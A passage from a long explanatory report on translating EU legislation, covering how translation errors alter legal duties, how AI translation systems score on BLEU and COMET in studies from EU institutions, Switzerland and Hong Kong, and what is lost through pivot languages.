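A translator can also change a law by making it more precise, as when "promptly" becomes "immediately". Vague wording helps legislators compromise and lets courts apply a rule to situations nobody foresaw. Biel sees a tension between this flexibility and the accuracy that legal translation demands. The other language may also lack an equally vague word.

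Some terms are vague because member states are supposed to fill them in. Somssich calls these "empty terms", following the legal linguist Colin Robertson, whose example is "competent authority". If a translator wrote "ministry" instead, a country that gave the task to an independent agency would seem to be breaking the rule.

Directives also use umbrella terms that cover several national concepts, such as the different ways of ending a contract. German law distinguishes between *Kündigung*, which ends a contract for the future, and *Rücktritt*, which unwinds it. If a directive deliberately covered both but the German version mentioned only one, the German parliament might leave the other out of its law. In a regulation, the narrower word would cause harm directly, because national legislators do not rephrase the text first.

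A single adjective can raise the standard for consent, as it did in the Greek GDPR's definition. In the English version, consent must be "unambiguous", which allows people to express it in different ways. The Greek version had *ρητή*, "explicit". The GDPR reserves explicit consent for riskier situations, such as the use of health data, so Greek companies seemed to face the stricter requirement every time they asked for consent. The Council of the EU replaced the word with *αδιαμφισβήτητη*, "unambiguous".

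Translation software tends to reduce an ambiguous term to one of its meanings. Suppose a source term has two possible senses, and the target language has a common word for each but only a rare one that covers both. A system that favours probable wording will tend to pick one of the common words, and its output will not show that there was a choice. Thellmann and colleagues give a simple example from a question about morality, in which DeepL translated the answer "Wrong" as *Faux*, meaning factually false. The context there showed which sense was right, but in a law, the legislators may have wanted to keep both. If one AI system made the same choice in most languages, judges comparing the versions would find a clear majority for a meaning that the legislators had never agreed on.

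Not all vagueness should be preserved. The drafter who wrote about a certificate for a machine "which must bear the owner's name" probably didn't notice that "which" could refer to either the certificate or the machine, and preserving that ambiguity would help nobody. But deliberate and accidental ambiguity can look the same in the text. A translator can ask the drafters which it is, but software that receives only the text cannot.

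### When a national concept replaces an EU one

A familiar legal term can add conditions that the EU legislators did not set. The GDPR applies to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people who "are in" the Union. The Spanish version used *residan* ("reside") until the Council of the EU replaced it with *se encuentren* ("are"). Residence is a legal status with its own tests, so the Spanish text, read literally, did not protect an Argentine tourist using a foreign app in Madrid, although the English text did.

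Another Spanish error gave regulators the power to "sanction" a company with a warning. These warnings concern plans that may break the rules later, so there is no breach to punish yet. The corrected text lets regulators "address" a warning to the company. The Spanish version also described a "statutory" duty of secrecy as *estatutaria*, which usually refers to the by-laws of a company or association, instead of *legal*.

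The Czech version of the GDPR used "judgments" in criminal cases instead of "convictions", the term in other versions. Since a judgment can also be an acquittal, the Czech rules covered more data than the legislators intended.

All of these had a better translation, but sometimes there is none. Somssich lists "company", "contract", "warranty" and "invalidity" as words whose meaning in EU law may differ from their meaning in national law, so even a correct translation can mislead a national lawyer. Where EU drafters have chosen a neutral term instead, a machine translation system trained on national legal texts may replace it with the national term because that sounds more natural.

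### What a reader can notice

Someone who reads only one language version can notice an error if it breaks the grammar, contradicts another provision or leads to an absurd result. Fluent AI output makes grammar a less useful clue by creating what Biel calls an "illusion of quality". Comparing versions reveals most of the remaining errors, but not those that translators copied from the source or those where matching words refer to different legal concepts.

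| Error | Effect on the rule | Can a reader of one version notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Modal verb | A duty becomes optional, or an option compulsory | Rarely |
| Negation | Reverses a duty or condition | If the result is absurd |
| Comparative or number | Moves or reverses a limit | If it leaves a gap or contradiction |
| "And" or "or" | Widens or narrows the conditions | Rarely; comparison also fails if the source is wrong |
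| Qualifier | Applies a condition to too much or too little | Rarely |
| Wrong person | Moves a duty to someone else | If the result is absurd |
| Inconsistent term | Suggests two concepts instead of one | Yes, by reading the whole act |
| Cross-reference | Attaches the wrong conditions | Yes, by looking up the reference |
| Omission | Removes a condition, limit or exception | If the sentence no longer works |
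| Too much precision | Settles what the legislators left open | Almost never |
| National concept | Brings in national conditions | Rarely; comparing words may not show it either |

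## How well do AI systems translate legislation?

AI systems score well on the usual tests of translating EU legislation. But these tests mostly measure how closely a translation resembles an existing human translation, so a high score does not guarantee that the text imposes the same duties as the original.

### The European Parliament's experiment

In 2026 the Parliament's translation service tested whether a language model translates laws better after extra training on the Parliament's own translations. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Lorini, Vlaic and colleagues, 2026) started with EuroLLM-22B, an open model with 22 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Its developers trained it on text in 35 languages, with an emphasis on the EU's official ones. Because the model is open, an institution can modify it and run it on its own computers, which matters for confidential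 drafts.

The researchers chose 112 legislative documents with English originals. They drew 26,000 sentence pairs for each of the other 23 official languages from Euramis, the institutions' translation database. They used 20,000 of these pairs for training, 2,000 to monitor training and 4,000 for testing. Removing duplicates and faulty pairs left 86,883 test sentences, about 3,800 per language. A second collection of the same size came from 3,113 other documents, such as resolutions and briefings.

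They then fine-tuned the model, meaning they continued its training on these smaller, specialised collections. To save computing power, they left the original parameters unchanged and trained only additional ones, about 0.3% of the total. The version that did best on legislation was trained on the general texts first, then on the legislative ones.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same test sentences to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic. Every system received one sentence at a time and a plain instruction to translate it, with no examples, glossary or surrounding text.

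### How BLEU and COMET work

BLEU compares a machine translation with a reference, a human translation of the same text, and counts the word sequences they share. Let *p*₁ be the share of the machine translation's single words that also occur in the reference, *p*₂ the share of its two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. Then

BLEU = 100 × *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^¼

*B* is a penalty for translations that are too short. If the machine translation has *c* words and the reference has *r*, *B* is 1 when *c* is at least *r*, and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) when *c* is smaller.

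Suppose the reference translation is "The operator shall notify the authority within 24 hours." Replacing "shall" with "may" removes the duty, but the sentence still gets a BLEU score of 71, because it shares 9 of its 10 words with the reference (counting the full stop as a word), 7 of its 9 two-word sequences, 5 of its 8 three-word sequences and 4 of its 7 four-word sequences. "The operator must inform the authority within 24 hours." imposes the same duty as the reference but scores only 58. Researchers normally compute BLEU over thousands of sentences, which evens out some of these distortions, but a higher score still only means that more of the wording matches the reference.

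COMET is itself a neural network. It converts the source sentence, the machine translation and the reference into lists of numbers and calculates a score from them, usually reported on a scale from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. Its developers trained it on translations that people had rated, adjusting it until its scores came close to the human ratings. COMET can therefore score "must inform" as a good substitute for "shall notify". But it estimates general quality and has no separate step for working out who must do what, so one wrong word in an otherwise excellent sentence may lower the score very little.

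### The results

The table below shows how the systems scored on the legislative test sentences. The last column gives the translation edit rate, roughly the number of changes per 100 words needed to turn the output into the reference translation, so lower is better.

| System | BLEU | COMET | Edit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B, base model | 49.66 | 90.53 | 41.41 |
| EuroLLM-22B, best fine-tuned version | 63.17 | 92.32 | 29.77 |
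| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without examples | 53.90 | 91.25 | 37.14 |

Fine-tuning also helped more with laws than with other texts. Training on legislation alone raised the BLEU score for legislative sentences by 12.30 points, while training on the general collection raised the score for general sentences by 7.10. Lorini and colleagues attribute the difference to the set phrases and numbering in EU law, which form recurring patterns that a small number of trained parameters can capture.

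They conclude that the fine-tuned model "decisively" outperforms Claude. It leads by more than nine points in BLEU but only about one in COMET, which suggests that much of the advantage lies in wording rather than meaning. The fine-tuned model had learned the Parliament's house phrasing, which the reference translations also used, so Claude could translate a sentence correctly and still lose points for choosing other words.

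House phrasing has some legal value because EU translators have to reuse established terms. A model that already uses those terms saves translators work, and a lower edit rate is some evidence of this. But many of the edits included in that rate would only replace one correct word with another.

### How far the results carry over to a new law

The fine-tuned model also had the advantage of being tested on sentences from the same 112 documents it was trained on, because the researchers shuffled the sentences before dividing them into training and test sets. If a sentence from Article 12 was in the test set, its neighbours in Articles 11 and 13 were probably in the training data, along with translations of the same defined terms. The researchers looked for near-identical sentences across the two sets, but related sentences could still share vocabulary.

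The 23 language collections also shared English sentences, drawing on only 30,861 different ones. If the researchers split each language's sentences into training and test sets separately, as their description suggests, the model had probably trained on the English versions of most French test sentences, paired with a Spanish or Polish translation. A model translating a new law would not have this advantage, so a better test would hold back entire laws, preferably ones adopted after the training data ends.

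EuroLLM's base model scored almost 12 BLEU points higher on legislation than on general institutional texts. Lorini and colleagues think the likely reason is that its original training data included EU laws. Claude may have been trained on some of these laws too, since EU legislation is public in all the official languages and the European Commission has published a large translation memory of it since 2007.

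The researchers gave Claude no examples, to isolate the effect of fine-tuning. A translator could have given it a glossary, the older law that the new one amends, and a few approved translations. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the value of 20,000 examples per language than of which model would do better in a well-equipped translation department. Anthropic and other companies have since released stronger models.

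The test sentences were between 40 and 400 characters long, with an average of 29 words. Many sentences in EU legislation are longer, often with several conditions and exceptions, where it is harder to tell what a "not" or a qualifier applies to. Because each system received one sentence at a time, the experiment could not measure whether a system used the same term throughout a law.

### What the scores leave out

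Nobody rated whether the translations had the same legal effect as the English. Lorini and colleagues recommend that specialised translators rate this next, since no automatic measure fully captures legal equivalence. Without those ratings, the experiment cannot show how many duties turned into permissions or how many exceptions disappeared.

Such errors would barely lower average scores if they were rare. If a system reversed the meaning of one sentence in 500, and COMET took off as much as 50 points each time, the average would fall by 0.1 points. Yet a law with 500 sentences would on average contain one reversed rule.

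Some evidence from Switzerland suggests that automatic scores are a poor guide to how well individual legal sentences are translated. In *Reasoning Before Translation*, An, Jungo and colleagues (2026) asked a legal expert to rate 240 translations from 1 to 10 for accuracy, fluency and preservation of legal meaning, and compared the ratings with four automatic measures. COMET's scores matched the expert's ratings most closely, but the correlation was only 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. COMET therefore accounted for about 6% of the variation in the ratings (0.24 squared). For chrF, which resembles BLEU but compares sequences of letters, the correlation was 0.05.

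COMET may still be useful for comparing systems, because a measure can judge single sentences poorly and still rank systems correctly over thousands of them. The expert's ratings were also an imperfect standard. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) calls human evaluation the gold standard but notes that evaluators differ in skill, training, motivation and leniency. With only one rater, we can't tell how much of the disagreement was due to COMET and how much to the rater.

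### Why Finnish does badly on BLEU and well on COMET

The two measures also disagree about which languages the Parliament's best model translates well. The ranks below are out of 23.

| Language | BLEU | BLEU rank | COMET | COMET rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 70.1 | 5 | 91.0 | 19 |
| Finnish | 48.6 | 22 | 94.4 | 2 (tied with Czech) |
| German | 55.5 | 19 | 89.8 | 21 |
| Maltese | 71.6 | 2 | 81.5 | 23 |

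Finnish often uses word endings where French uses separate words. For example, "to the authority" is a single word, *viranomaiselle*. If a system chooses a different ending, BLEU counts the whole word as wrong, along with every sequence that contains it. If it chooses a different preposition in French, the noun would still match. Lorini and colleagues therefore warn that BLEU alone would severely underestimate translation quality in about a third of the EU's languages.

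They consider COMET more reliable here because it is less sensitive to word forms. That is reasonable for Finnish, but COMET has its own weaknesses. The model's Maltese output was closer to the human reference than its output in any other language, with an edit rate of 19.6, yet it had by far the lowest COMET score. The most likely reason is that the language model inside COMET was trained on little or no Maltese and so could not score it well.

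So neither ranking shows that the Finnish version of a law would be safer to rely on than the French one. Both measures are better suited to comparing two systems in the same language. If an institution set one minimum score for all 24 languages, it would be stricter with some of them for reasons unrelated to the law.

### The Commission's own systems

The European Commission has offered eTranslation, a dedicated translation system, since 2017. Moran, Rodriguez and colleagues needed to translate privacy policies into all the EU's languages, so in *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026) they compared eTranslation with GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. They tested both by translating 77 EU legal documents about data protection from English into 21 languages.

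eTranslation won by a wide margin. Its COMET scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.96, depending on the language, and GPT-4o's from 0.49 to 0.81. But when the researchers repeated the test on FLORES+, a collection of general texts with professional translations, the two systems were almost level. They suspect that eTranslation had trained on some of the 77 documents or on similar ones.

Prior training could explain why eTranslation scored so high on the legal texts, but it is unlikely to explain why GPT-4o scored so low. A COMET score of 0.49 normally indicates a very poor translation, and GPT-4o did not score this poorly on general texts in the same languages. A technical problem may have contributed to the low score. For example, GPT-4o may have cut long passages short, or COMET may have been unable to process them in full. The result supports using eTranslation for EU texts, but the true gap in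 quality is probably much smaller than the gap in scores.

Moran and colleagues also had a Swiss-trained lawyer check eTranslation's French, German and Croatian versions of five privacy policies. The lawyer found a few critical problems, mostly passages left in English, which the researchers' software then had translated. The less serious problems included small inconsistencies in modal expressions, the words that distinguish a duty from a permission. These inconsistencies did not affect the study, which was about what kinds of data companies collect, but a lawyer checking a regulation might have rated them more serious.

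On 16 July 2026 the European Commission's translation department released its own language model, the EU Institutional LLM. The Commission explains that existing models learn mainly from web pages, where most EU languages are scarce. In Common Crawl, a widely used collection of web text, Latvian makes up 0.09%, Irish 0.07% and Maltese 0.03%. The twelve least represented official EU languages together make up 2.4%.

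The department's engineers continued training Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, on Euramis, with at least a billion tokens for each of the smaller languages. Unlike the Parliament's researchers, they updated the whole model. The work needed a supercomputer, and EuroHPC JU's *Leveraging high quality internal data of the European Institutions at scale* records an allocation of 50,000 node hours (a node hour is one of the machine's computers running for an hour) on Leonardo in Bologna, from July 2024 to July 2025.

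Slator (2026), a news site for the translation industry, reports that the Commission's new model beat the original Mixtral in every language tested on a benchmark of EU institutional texts, which shows that the training helped. But Mistral released Mixtral in 2023, and the comparison doesn't show whether the new model translates laws better than eTranslation, the Parliament's model or a current commercial one. So far the Commission uses the model to summarise documents, and it plans to use later versions in more of its language tools. Organisations based in the EU can download and modify the model.

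The department has also published EU MMLU, a test of more than 1,000 multiple-choice questions in 16 official languages. Professional translators and students translated the questions without AI, which avoids the kind of errors that Thellmann and colleagues found in machine-translated tests. The test will help show how well models understand the smaller languages, but a model can answer questions correctly in a language and still mistranslate a legal duty into that language.

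### Evidence from Switzerland

Swiss federal laws are equally authentic in German, French and Italian, so Switzerland has much the same problem as the EU, with fewer languages. *SwiLTra-Bench* (Niklaus, Merane and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 180,000 pairs of Swiss legal texts and their translations, including laws, press releases and headnotes, which are short summaries of court decisions.

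The leading general language models did best across all three kinds of text. Dedicated translation systems were excellent on laws but weaker on headnotes. This fits the Parliament's finding that repetitive legislative language is easy to learn. A system that translates laws well may therefore do less well on other legal texts.

Fine-tuning made small open models much better, but they still performed worse than the best general models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the Parliament's experiment, however, the fine-tuned model, EuroLLM-22B, outperformed a newer Claude. The studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but size is probably one factor, since EuroLLM-22B is considerably larger than the models usually called small.

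An and colleagues continued the Swiss work with models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and 18,100 test sentences from Swiss laws. OpenAI's o3, which reasons step by step before answering, had the highest COMET score, 85.92. The best small model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, scored 82.49 before training and 82.45 after ordinary fine-tuning. Adding another model's written reasoning to the training examples lowered its score to 79.02.

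Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and training favours those with higher rewards, did help. Gemma produced four translations of each sentence, and those closest to the official text, as measured by chrF, received the highest rewards. This raised its COMET score to 83.08. Like BLEU, the method favours similarity to the official wording, so it can penalise a correct alternative more than a translation that wrongly uses "may".

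The small amount of training data probably explains why fine-tuning did so little here. An and colleagues had about 18,000 training pairs across all their languages, while the Parliament's researchers had 20,000 for each of 23 languages. EU institutions have far more such material than most national administrations, so the Parliament's gains may be hard to repeat elsewhere.

### Evidence from Hong Kong

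Hong Kong's legislation is equally authentic in English and Chinese, and both are official languages of its courts. *TransLaw* (Xuan and Kit, 2026) gathered 344 Court of Final Appeal judgments with professional translations and tested 13 language models on translating them from English into Chinese. The judgments share the strict terminology of legislation, though they are not legislation themselves.

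The researchers first had each model translate alone. Then they set up a team of seven agents, all copies of the same model with different instructions. One divided the text and coordinated the work, one looked up legal terms in the Hong Kong government's official glossaries, and one translated. The other four checked the meaning, terms, citations and style, and sent the sentence back if they found a problem. The models needed at most three rounds of translation and checking.

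The team of agents did much better than the single model. With GPT-4o, the score on a newer version of COMET rose from 69.42 to 85.12. Xuan and Kit then tested the system with one part removed at a time. With Qwen-14B, one of the smaller models, the full system scored 81.86. The score fell to 77.11 without the glossary, 78.81 without the agent that checked meaning, and 79.38 without access to sentences the system had already translated. The glossary made more difference than any of the checking agents, which suggests that Claude's results in the Parliament's test would also have improved with access to EU terminology.

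In this study, ten certified legal translators rated 200 passages from one 2021 judgment without knowing who or what had produced each translation. They rated the seven-agent system higher than the official human translation for accuracy, but lower for coherence and style.

That is the best result for AI in any of these studies, and GPT-4o is now an old model. But it comes from a single judgment, and a higher average for accuracy does not rule out serious errors. Where the English referred to "anti-China forces seeking to disrupt HK", the system wrote "some anti-China forces". In the evaluation, the extra word counted as a change of meaning. In a law, adding "some" could leave readers unsure who was covered.

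### Terms that are too new

Systems that learn from existing translations are least reliable when a law introduces a new concept. Somssich tested eTranslation on "predictive justice", a 2018 Commission paper's term for using algorithms to predict court decisions. By August 2024, the term had appeared in only six documents in the EU's law database.

The English word "justice" can mean fairness or the system of courts and judges. German has separate words, *Gerechtigkeit* for the first and *Justiz* for the second. The EU's terminology database translates "predictive justice" as *vorausschauende Justiz*, but eTranslation produced *vorausschauende Gerechtigkeit*, roughly "forward-looking fairness". If a regulation on predictive justice software used eTranslation's term, a German company that sold predictions of court rulings might not realise that the rules applied to it.

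One example cannot show how often this happens, and the system may have been given only the two words. With the rest of the law, which refers to courts and judgments, it might have chosen the right term. Users of eTranslation can now also upload their own glossaries, but somebody must first settle the German term, which is difficult when the concept is new.

Somssich found smaller mismatches too. The terminology database had Portuguese and Hungarian names for AI Watch, a Commission project that reviews national AI strategies, while eTranslation kept the English name. Somssich also cites a 2020 study of eTranslation's Slovenian by Mateja Arnejšek and Alenka Unk. They found that the system sometimes invented words in place of real ones, picked the wrong sense of ambiguous words, and used general words where the law needed a technical term.

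Somssich argues from this that translation software cannot create good new terms, because it works with a fixed vocabulary. That reasoning is out of date, since current systems build words from smaller pieces and a language model can easily propose ten Hungarian names for a new concept. The argument is stronger when it turns to choosing among those names. A term in a regulation becomes part of national law in every country that uses the language, so the choice depends on whether lawyers will understand it, whether it clashes with a national concept, and whether the language's speakers readily accept foreign words. Past translations offer little guidance when the concept has never been translated before.

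Performance also varies between languages. Biel reports that Stefaniak evaluated eTranslation in all 24 official languages in 2022 and found that its handling of legal terms varied widely with the language pair, the type of document and the term itself. We therefore could not infer how well a system translates "predictive justice" into German from a good result in French, where *justice* also has both meanings.

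### How translators use these systems

Most institutional translators already use machine translation for legal texts, but few rely on it alone. Biel cites a 2023 survey by Prieto Ramos of 474 people in 24 institutions, in which about 80% used it for legal translation. Prieto Ramos reports in *Patterns of Human-Machine Interaction in Legal and Institutional Translation* that translators incorporate and edit machine suggestions about two thirds of the time, and slightly less often in legal texts. They seldom translate from scratch, and the pattern was very similar across backgrounds and levels of experience.

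Other groups use machine translation less. Canavese and Cadwell (2024) surveyed the Swiss federal government's in-house translators and found that more than half used it regularly. The figure was 41% in a 2024 survey of freelancers in the United Kingdom, cited by Biel, but only 32 people took part. Institutions often have customised systems and offer training, which may explain part of the difference.

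For binding texts, translators in international institutions are more selective. According to Biel, they edit some machine suggestions, discard others, and rely mainly on translation memories to check how colleagues have solved the same problem. This makes sense because a translation memory shows which document a phrase comes from, such as a regulation or a press release, whereas a machine translation normally comes without a source. Prieto Ramos (2025) sees this work as increasingly hybrid but still dependent on translators' expertise.

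Less is known about large language models. Biel found no study of how legal translators use them. A survey of 252 professional translators found that in 2023 they used language models mainly as an aid alongside ordinary machine translation. Another survey, in 2025, covered 268 translators who already used generative AI, about a third of whom worked mainly on legal texts. Participants with strong subject knowledge and AI skills also used it for first drafts, though rarely for the most demanding work. Half of all participants found its output easier to revise than that of dedicated translation systems.

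If translators now edit machine output for much of their work, some of the "human" reference translations in recent test collections are partly machine translations. A system could then score higher for resembling an earlier system, and an error the translator missed would count as the right answer.

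## What is lost when a text passes through a pivot language?

Most EU legislation is drafted in English and translated directly into the other languages. A text drafted in Slovak may need two steps to reach Finnish, because an institution may have nobody who can translate directly between the two. One translator then puts the Slovak into a pivot language, and another translates that version into Finnish.

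The EU has 24 official languages, and a text may have to be translated from any of them into any of the other 23, which makes 24 × 23 = 552 directions. Translating everything through a single pivot language requires only 46 directions, 23 into the pivot and 23 out of it. This saves a great deal of staff and software, but it adds a step at which the meaning can change.

### The Court of Justice's pivots

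The EU's courts face this problem more than its legislators do, because a case can arrive in any official language. In its book on multilingualism, the Court of Justice of the European Union reports that the number of translation directions rose from 110 before 2004 to 552 in 2013. In 2001, ahead of the EU's 2004 enlargement, the Court planned a mixed system in which translators work directly from the original if someone in their unit can read it, and otherwise from a version in a pivot language.

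French is the natural pivot because the judges deliberate in it, and the French unit translates directly from every other official language. The Court also chose English, German, Italian and Spanish, and added Polish in October 2019. Each of these five covers a fixed group of languages:

| Original language | Pivot |
|---|---|
| Bulgarian, Dutch, Estonian, Finnish | German |
| Danish, Irish, Lithuanian, Maltese, Swedish | English |
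| Greek, Romanian, Slovenian | Italian |
| Hungarian, Latvian, Portuguese | Spanish |
| Croatian, Czech, Slovak | Polish |

A Slovenian court's questions may therefore reach Finnish readers through Italian. The Court paired Slovenian with Italian because it expected to find outside translators in Italy, which has a Slovenian-speaking minority.

The system applies to only three kinds of document: requests for preliminary rulings, certain submissions by the parties, and the rare opinion of an Advocate General that is not already in French or a pivot language. Judgments start in French, so they don't need a pivot.

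The Court also has several safeguards. A translator working into a pivot language knows that colleagues will depend on the result, and can consult a contact person in the unit of the original language. The colleagues who translate from the pivot version read it critically and may notice mistakes. If someone corrects the pivot version, the other units can easily make the same change. Every unit must be able to translate from the pivot languages, so no text should go through a chain of three or more translations.

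*The Limitations of a Multilingual Legal System* (McAuliffe, 2013) draws on interviews with 78 people who worked at the Court, including five judges and three Advocates General. The judges and Advocates General accepted that the Court needed some form of pivot translation, but several called it "dangerous" and thought it made existing translation problems worse. These are the impressions of a few people, not a count of errors. One judge described a similar problem with ordinary translation. When a judge reads the original documents and an assistant reads the French translation, they can end up reading "two slightly different cases".

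### What English does to *Sicherheit*

Translation through a pivot language loses meaning most easily where the pivot makes a distinction that the source language doesn't. The German word *Sicherheit* covers both safety, which is protection against accidents, and security, which is protection against deliberate attacks. If a German text requires airport operators to ensure the *Sicherheit* of passengers, and the English version says only "safety", translations made from the English can lose the duty to protect passengers against attacks.

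The German word *Sicherheit* can mean either safety or security, so the English translator has to choose. If the neighbouring articles are about runway lights and slippery floors, "safety" looks right. The French translator, who sees only the English, then writes *sécurité*, the usual word for safety in French aviation law, where *sûreté* means security. As a result, an airport that never screens baggage for weapons breaks the German version of the rule but not the English or French versions.

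The Spanish word *seguridad*, like the German *Sicherheit*, covers both safety and security, so a direct translation could have kept both meanings. Translating through English can lose one of them, because a careful Spanish translator who starts from "safety" may add *operacional*, as aviation texts do, to make clear that the rule is about accidents. A less careful translator would write plain *seguridad* and restore the German meaning by luck.

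The English translator could avoid this by writing "safety and security", but only after noticing the choice. Even then, using two words for the source's one might suggest two separate duties.

The opposite problem arises if the pivot has one word where the source has two. McAuliffe describes a French-language court order about companies that burned by-products of oil refining as fuel. The EU's waste directive used *réemploi* in French and "reuse" in English, a term that other EU texts on waste defined as using something again for its original purpose. The order instead used *réutilisation*, which most translators would also render as "reuse". With that translation, companies could have argued that hazardous waste escaped the strict rules because they were "reusing" it. The translator of this order happened to be an expert on waste and wrote "further use".

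That translation went straight from French into English. But if English had been a pivot and the translator had written "reuse", someone translating the English into Polish could not have known which French word "reuse" stood for.

Grammatical clues can disappear too. In the German medicines case, the feminine ending of the French *composées* showed that a condition did not apply to medicines. The English "compounded" has no gender, so a translator going from French to Spanish through English would lose the clue, even though Spanish also marks gender.

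### What happens with a 1% error rate

Suppose a German text goes into English, and then from English into the other 22 languages. Suppose also that each step has a 1% chance of changing the meaning of a sentence. Nobody knows the real rate for legislation, so this only illustrates how errors combine. A sentence in French is correct if both steps were correct, so the chance that it is wrong is

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199, or about 2%.

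About half of that risk comes from the step into English, and every later version inherits those errors. For a law of 500 sentences, the expected numbers are:

| | Directly from German | Through English |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sentences in the English version | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong sentences in each other translation | 5 | about 10 |
| Wrong sentences that all 23 translations share | almost none | about 5 |

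The last row matters most, because comparing the translations with each other will not reveal those five errors. If two people translate the same sentence directly from German, the chance that both make the same mistake is at most 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If both work from the English version, the chance is about 1 in 100, because both copy any mistake in the English. When that happens, all 23 translations agree and only the German text differs, so anyone looking for the odd version out would suspect the German, which is the only correct one.

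The difference is probably smaller in practice. A confusing sentence can mislead several translators in the same way even if they all work from the original, and translators working from a pivot sometimes notice that a sentence makes no sense and ask about it, as the Court hopes they will. Neither point reduces the difference much if the pivot version reads well, as "the safety of passengers" does.

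A British competition case about price-fixing in replica sports kits shows the value of translations made independently of each other. The case depended partly on how the EU's General Court had defined a "concerted practice", a form of collusion between competitors. The General Court's English judgment implied that a company took part only if it told a competitor about its own plans. On McAuliffe's reading, the French original meant that hearing the competitor's plans was enough. The difference mattered because a witness for one retailer said he had listened to others without revealing his own intentions.

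The British tribunal compared the English version with the French, German, Italian and Spanish ones and concluded that the English was wrong. If the German, Italian and Spanish translators had worked from the English, they would probably have repeated its mistake, and most of the versions would have supported the wrong reading.

### Translation software without a pivot

Translation software has also relied on English as a pivot, because most translated sentences available for training have English on one side. In *462 Machine Translation Systems for Europe*, Koehn, Birch and Steinberger (2009) trained a separate system for every pair of 22 EU languages, mostly on legal texts, and compared direct translation with translation through English for 420 pairs.

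Pivoting through English raised the BLEU score by more than two points for about two thirds of the language pairs and lowered it by that much for only 19. A French pivot lowered it for 348. Koehn and colleagues doubted that English was linguistically better suited as a pivot, and thought it more likely that most of the texts had been written in English. If so, most German and Finnish versions were translations from English, and translating from German to Finnish through English meant returning to something close to the original. This would not happen with a law first written in German.

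They also tried translating from several existing versions at once and combining the results, which usually raised scores by two to five points. This could help with a word like *Sicherheit*, because a system given both the German and the English would have evidence that "safety" was too narrow. *Bridging Language Gaps* (2025), a review of multilingual search, cites research on the related idea of using several pivots, in which three pivots reduced ambiguity compared with one.

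Ten years after those 462 systems, the Commission's eTranslation still used English as a pivot for nearly every pair of other languages. *Neural Translation for the European Union (NTEU) Project* (Bié, Cerdà-i-Cucó and colleagues, 2020) set out a plan to replace the pivot with a direct engine for every combination. The EU-funded project ran from September 2019 to August 2021 and produced 552 engines.

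To test its engines, the NTEU project asked native speakers of the target language to score 500 sentences per engine from 0 to 100. They saw a human translation, NTEU's output and Google Translate's output, without knowing which was which. *Neural Translation for EU project* (2021) reports that about 90% of the engines scored significantly higher than Google. It also reports that NTEU's lead was often very large for uncommon language pairs, where Google used a pivot language.

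| Direction | NTEU | Google | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek to Romanian | 46.5 | 9.8 | 36.7 |
| Czech to Romanian | 87.0 | 76.3 | 10.7 |
| English to Romanian | 95.1 | 89.2 | 5.9 |
| English to German | 76.8 | 48.6 | 28.2 |
| Spanish to English | 91.4 | 88.7 | 2.7 |

The pivot cannot explain all of NTEU's lead over Google. NTEU led by 28 points from English to German, which needs no pivot, but by only 11 from Czech to Romanian. In *Neural Translation for European Union (NTEU)*, García-Martínez, Bié and colleagues say they adapted the engines to the language of public administration. The test documents came from the Commission's translation service, so NTEU had an advantage over a general system whether or not Google used a pivot. A fairer test would compare direct and pivot translation using engines trained on the same data.

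The evaluators didn't need to know the source language either, so they might not have noticed if the human translation had itself narrowed a term.

### Do language models use English internally?

A large language model can translate between any two languages it was trained on, so nobody has to build 552 engines or choose a pivot. But the model may still use English as a pivot without being told to. This idea comes from *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler et al., 2024), which studied Llama 2, a Meta model trained mostly on English.

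A language model processes text in many successive layers before it computes the probabilities for the next token. Researchers can run that last calculation on the output of an earlier layer to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. When Llama 2 translates between two languages other than English, the English word often looks likely in the middle layers, before the word in the target language becomes more likely.

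Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, repeated this kind of test on more models. The English signal was strong in Llama 2, weaker in Aya-23 and weaker still in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. They also compared the models' internal states with those each model usually has for text in each language. This second method found much less English in the same states. They conclude that the two methods measure different things and that neither proves that a model has a single internal language.

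Even if a model leans towards English internally, it may lose less meaning than a written pivot does. Its internal state consists of thousands of numbers, which could in principle represent both senses of *Sicherheit* at once, whereas the written word "safety" conveys only one. But the Court's translators can read and correct a pivot text, while a user has no practical way to check the model's internal state.

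A language that a model knows can strongly affect how it reads another one. Zhang, Aycock and Miyao (2026), in *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning*, gave models sentences in disguised languages with translations into a known language, and asked about the disguised languages' grammar. When the translations were in Japanese, which puts the verb last, Gemma 4 wrongly said that 74% of the languages without this word order had it, compared with 15% when it had no translations. The task was a grammar puzzle rather than a translation test, so the result is only suggestive evidence about pivot translation.

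English can also act as a pivot when a model reasons in writing before answering. Many models often reason in English even when the question is in another language. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) gives an example in which the original text said that a man had sent two letters to each of several people. In its English reasoning, the model changed this to two letters in total, and so gave a wrong answer. A similar error in a rule about notifying creditors might leave most of them without notice.

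### Forcing messages through English

Developers increasingly divide work between several AI agents, which pass their results to each other as text, often in English whatever language the user writes in. *Translating the Translator* (Agrawal, Feng and Leung, 2026) measures what is lost this way, using the model Aya-23-8B and 300 reading-comprehension questions in each of four languages.

In the simplest set-up, a single agent read a passage and answered a question about it in the same language. In a second set-up, one agent extracted the relevant facts and another answered from those facts alone, still in the original language. In the English version of the second set-up, the model translated the same facts into English, answered in English and translated the answer back. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the expected one.

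| Language | One agent | Two agents, original language | Two agents, through English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 63.7% | 55.3% | 42.3% |
| Arabic | 54.7% | 43.0% | 26.3% |
| Chinese | 62.7% | 51.0% | 23.3% |
| Hindi | 57.0% | 44.3% | 13.7% |

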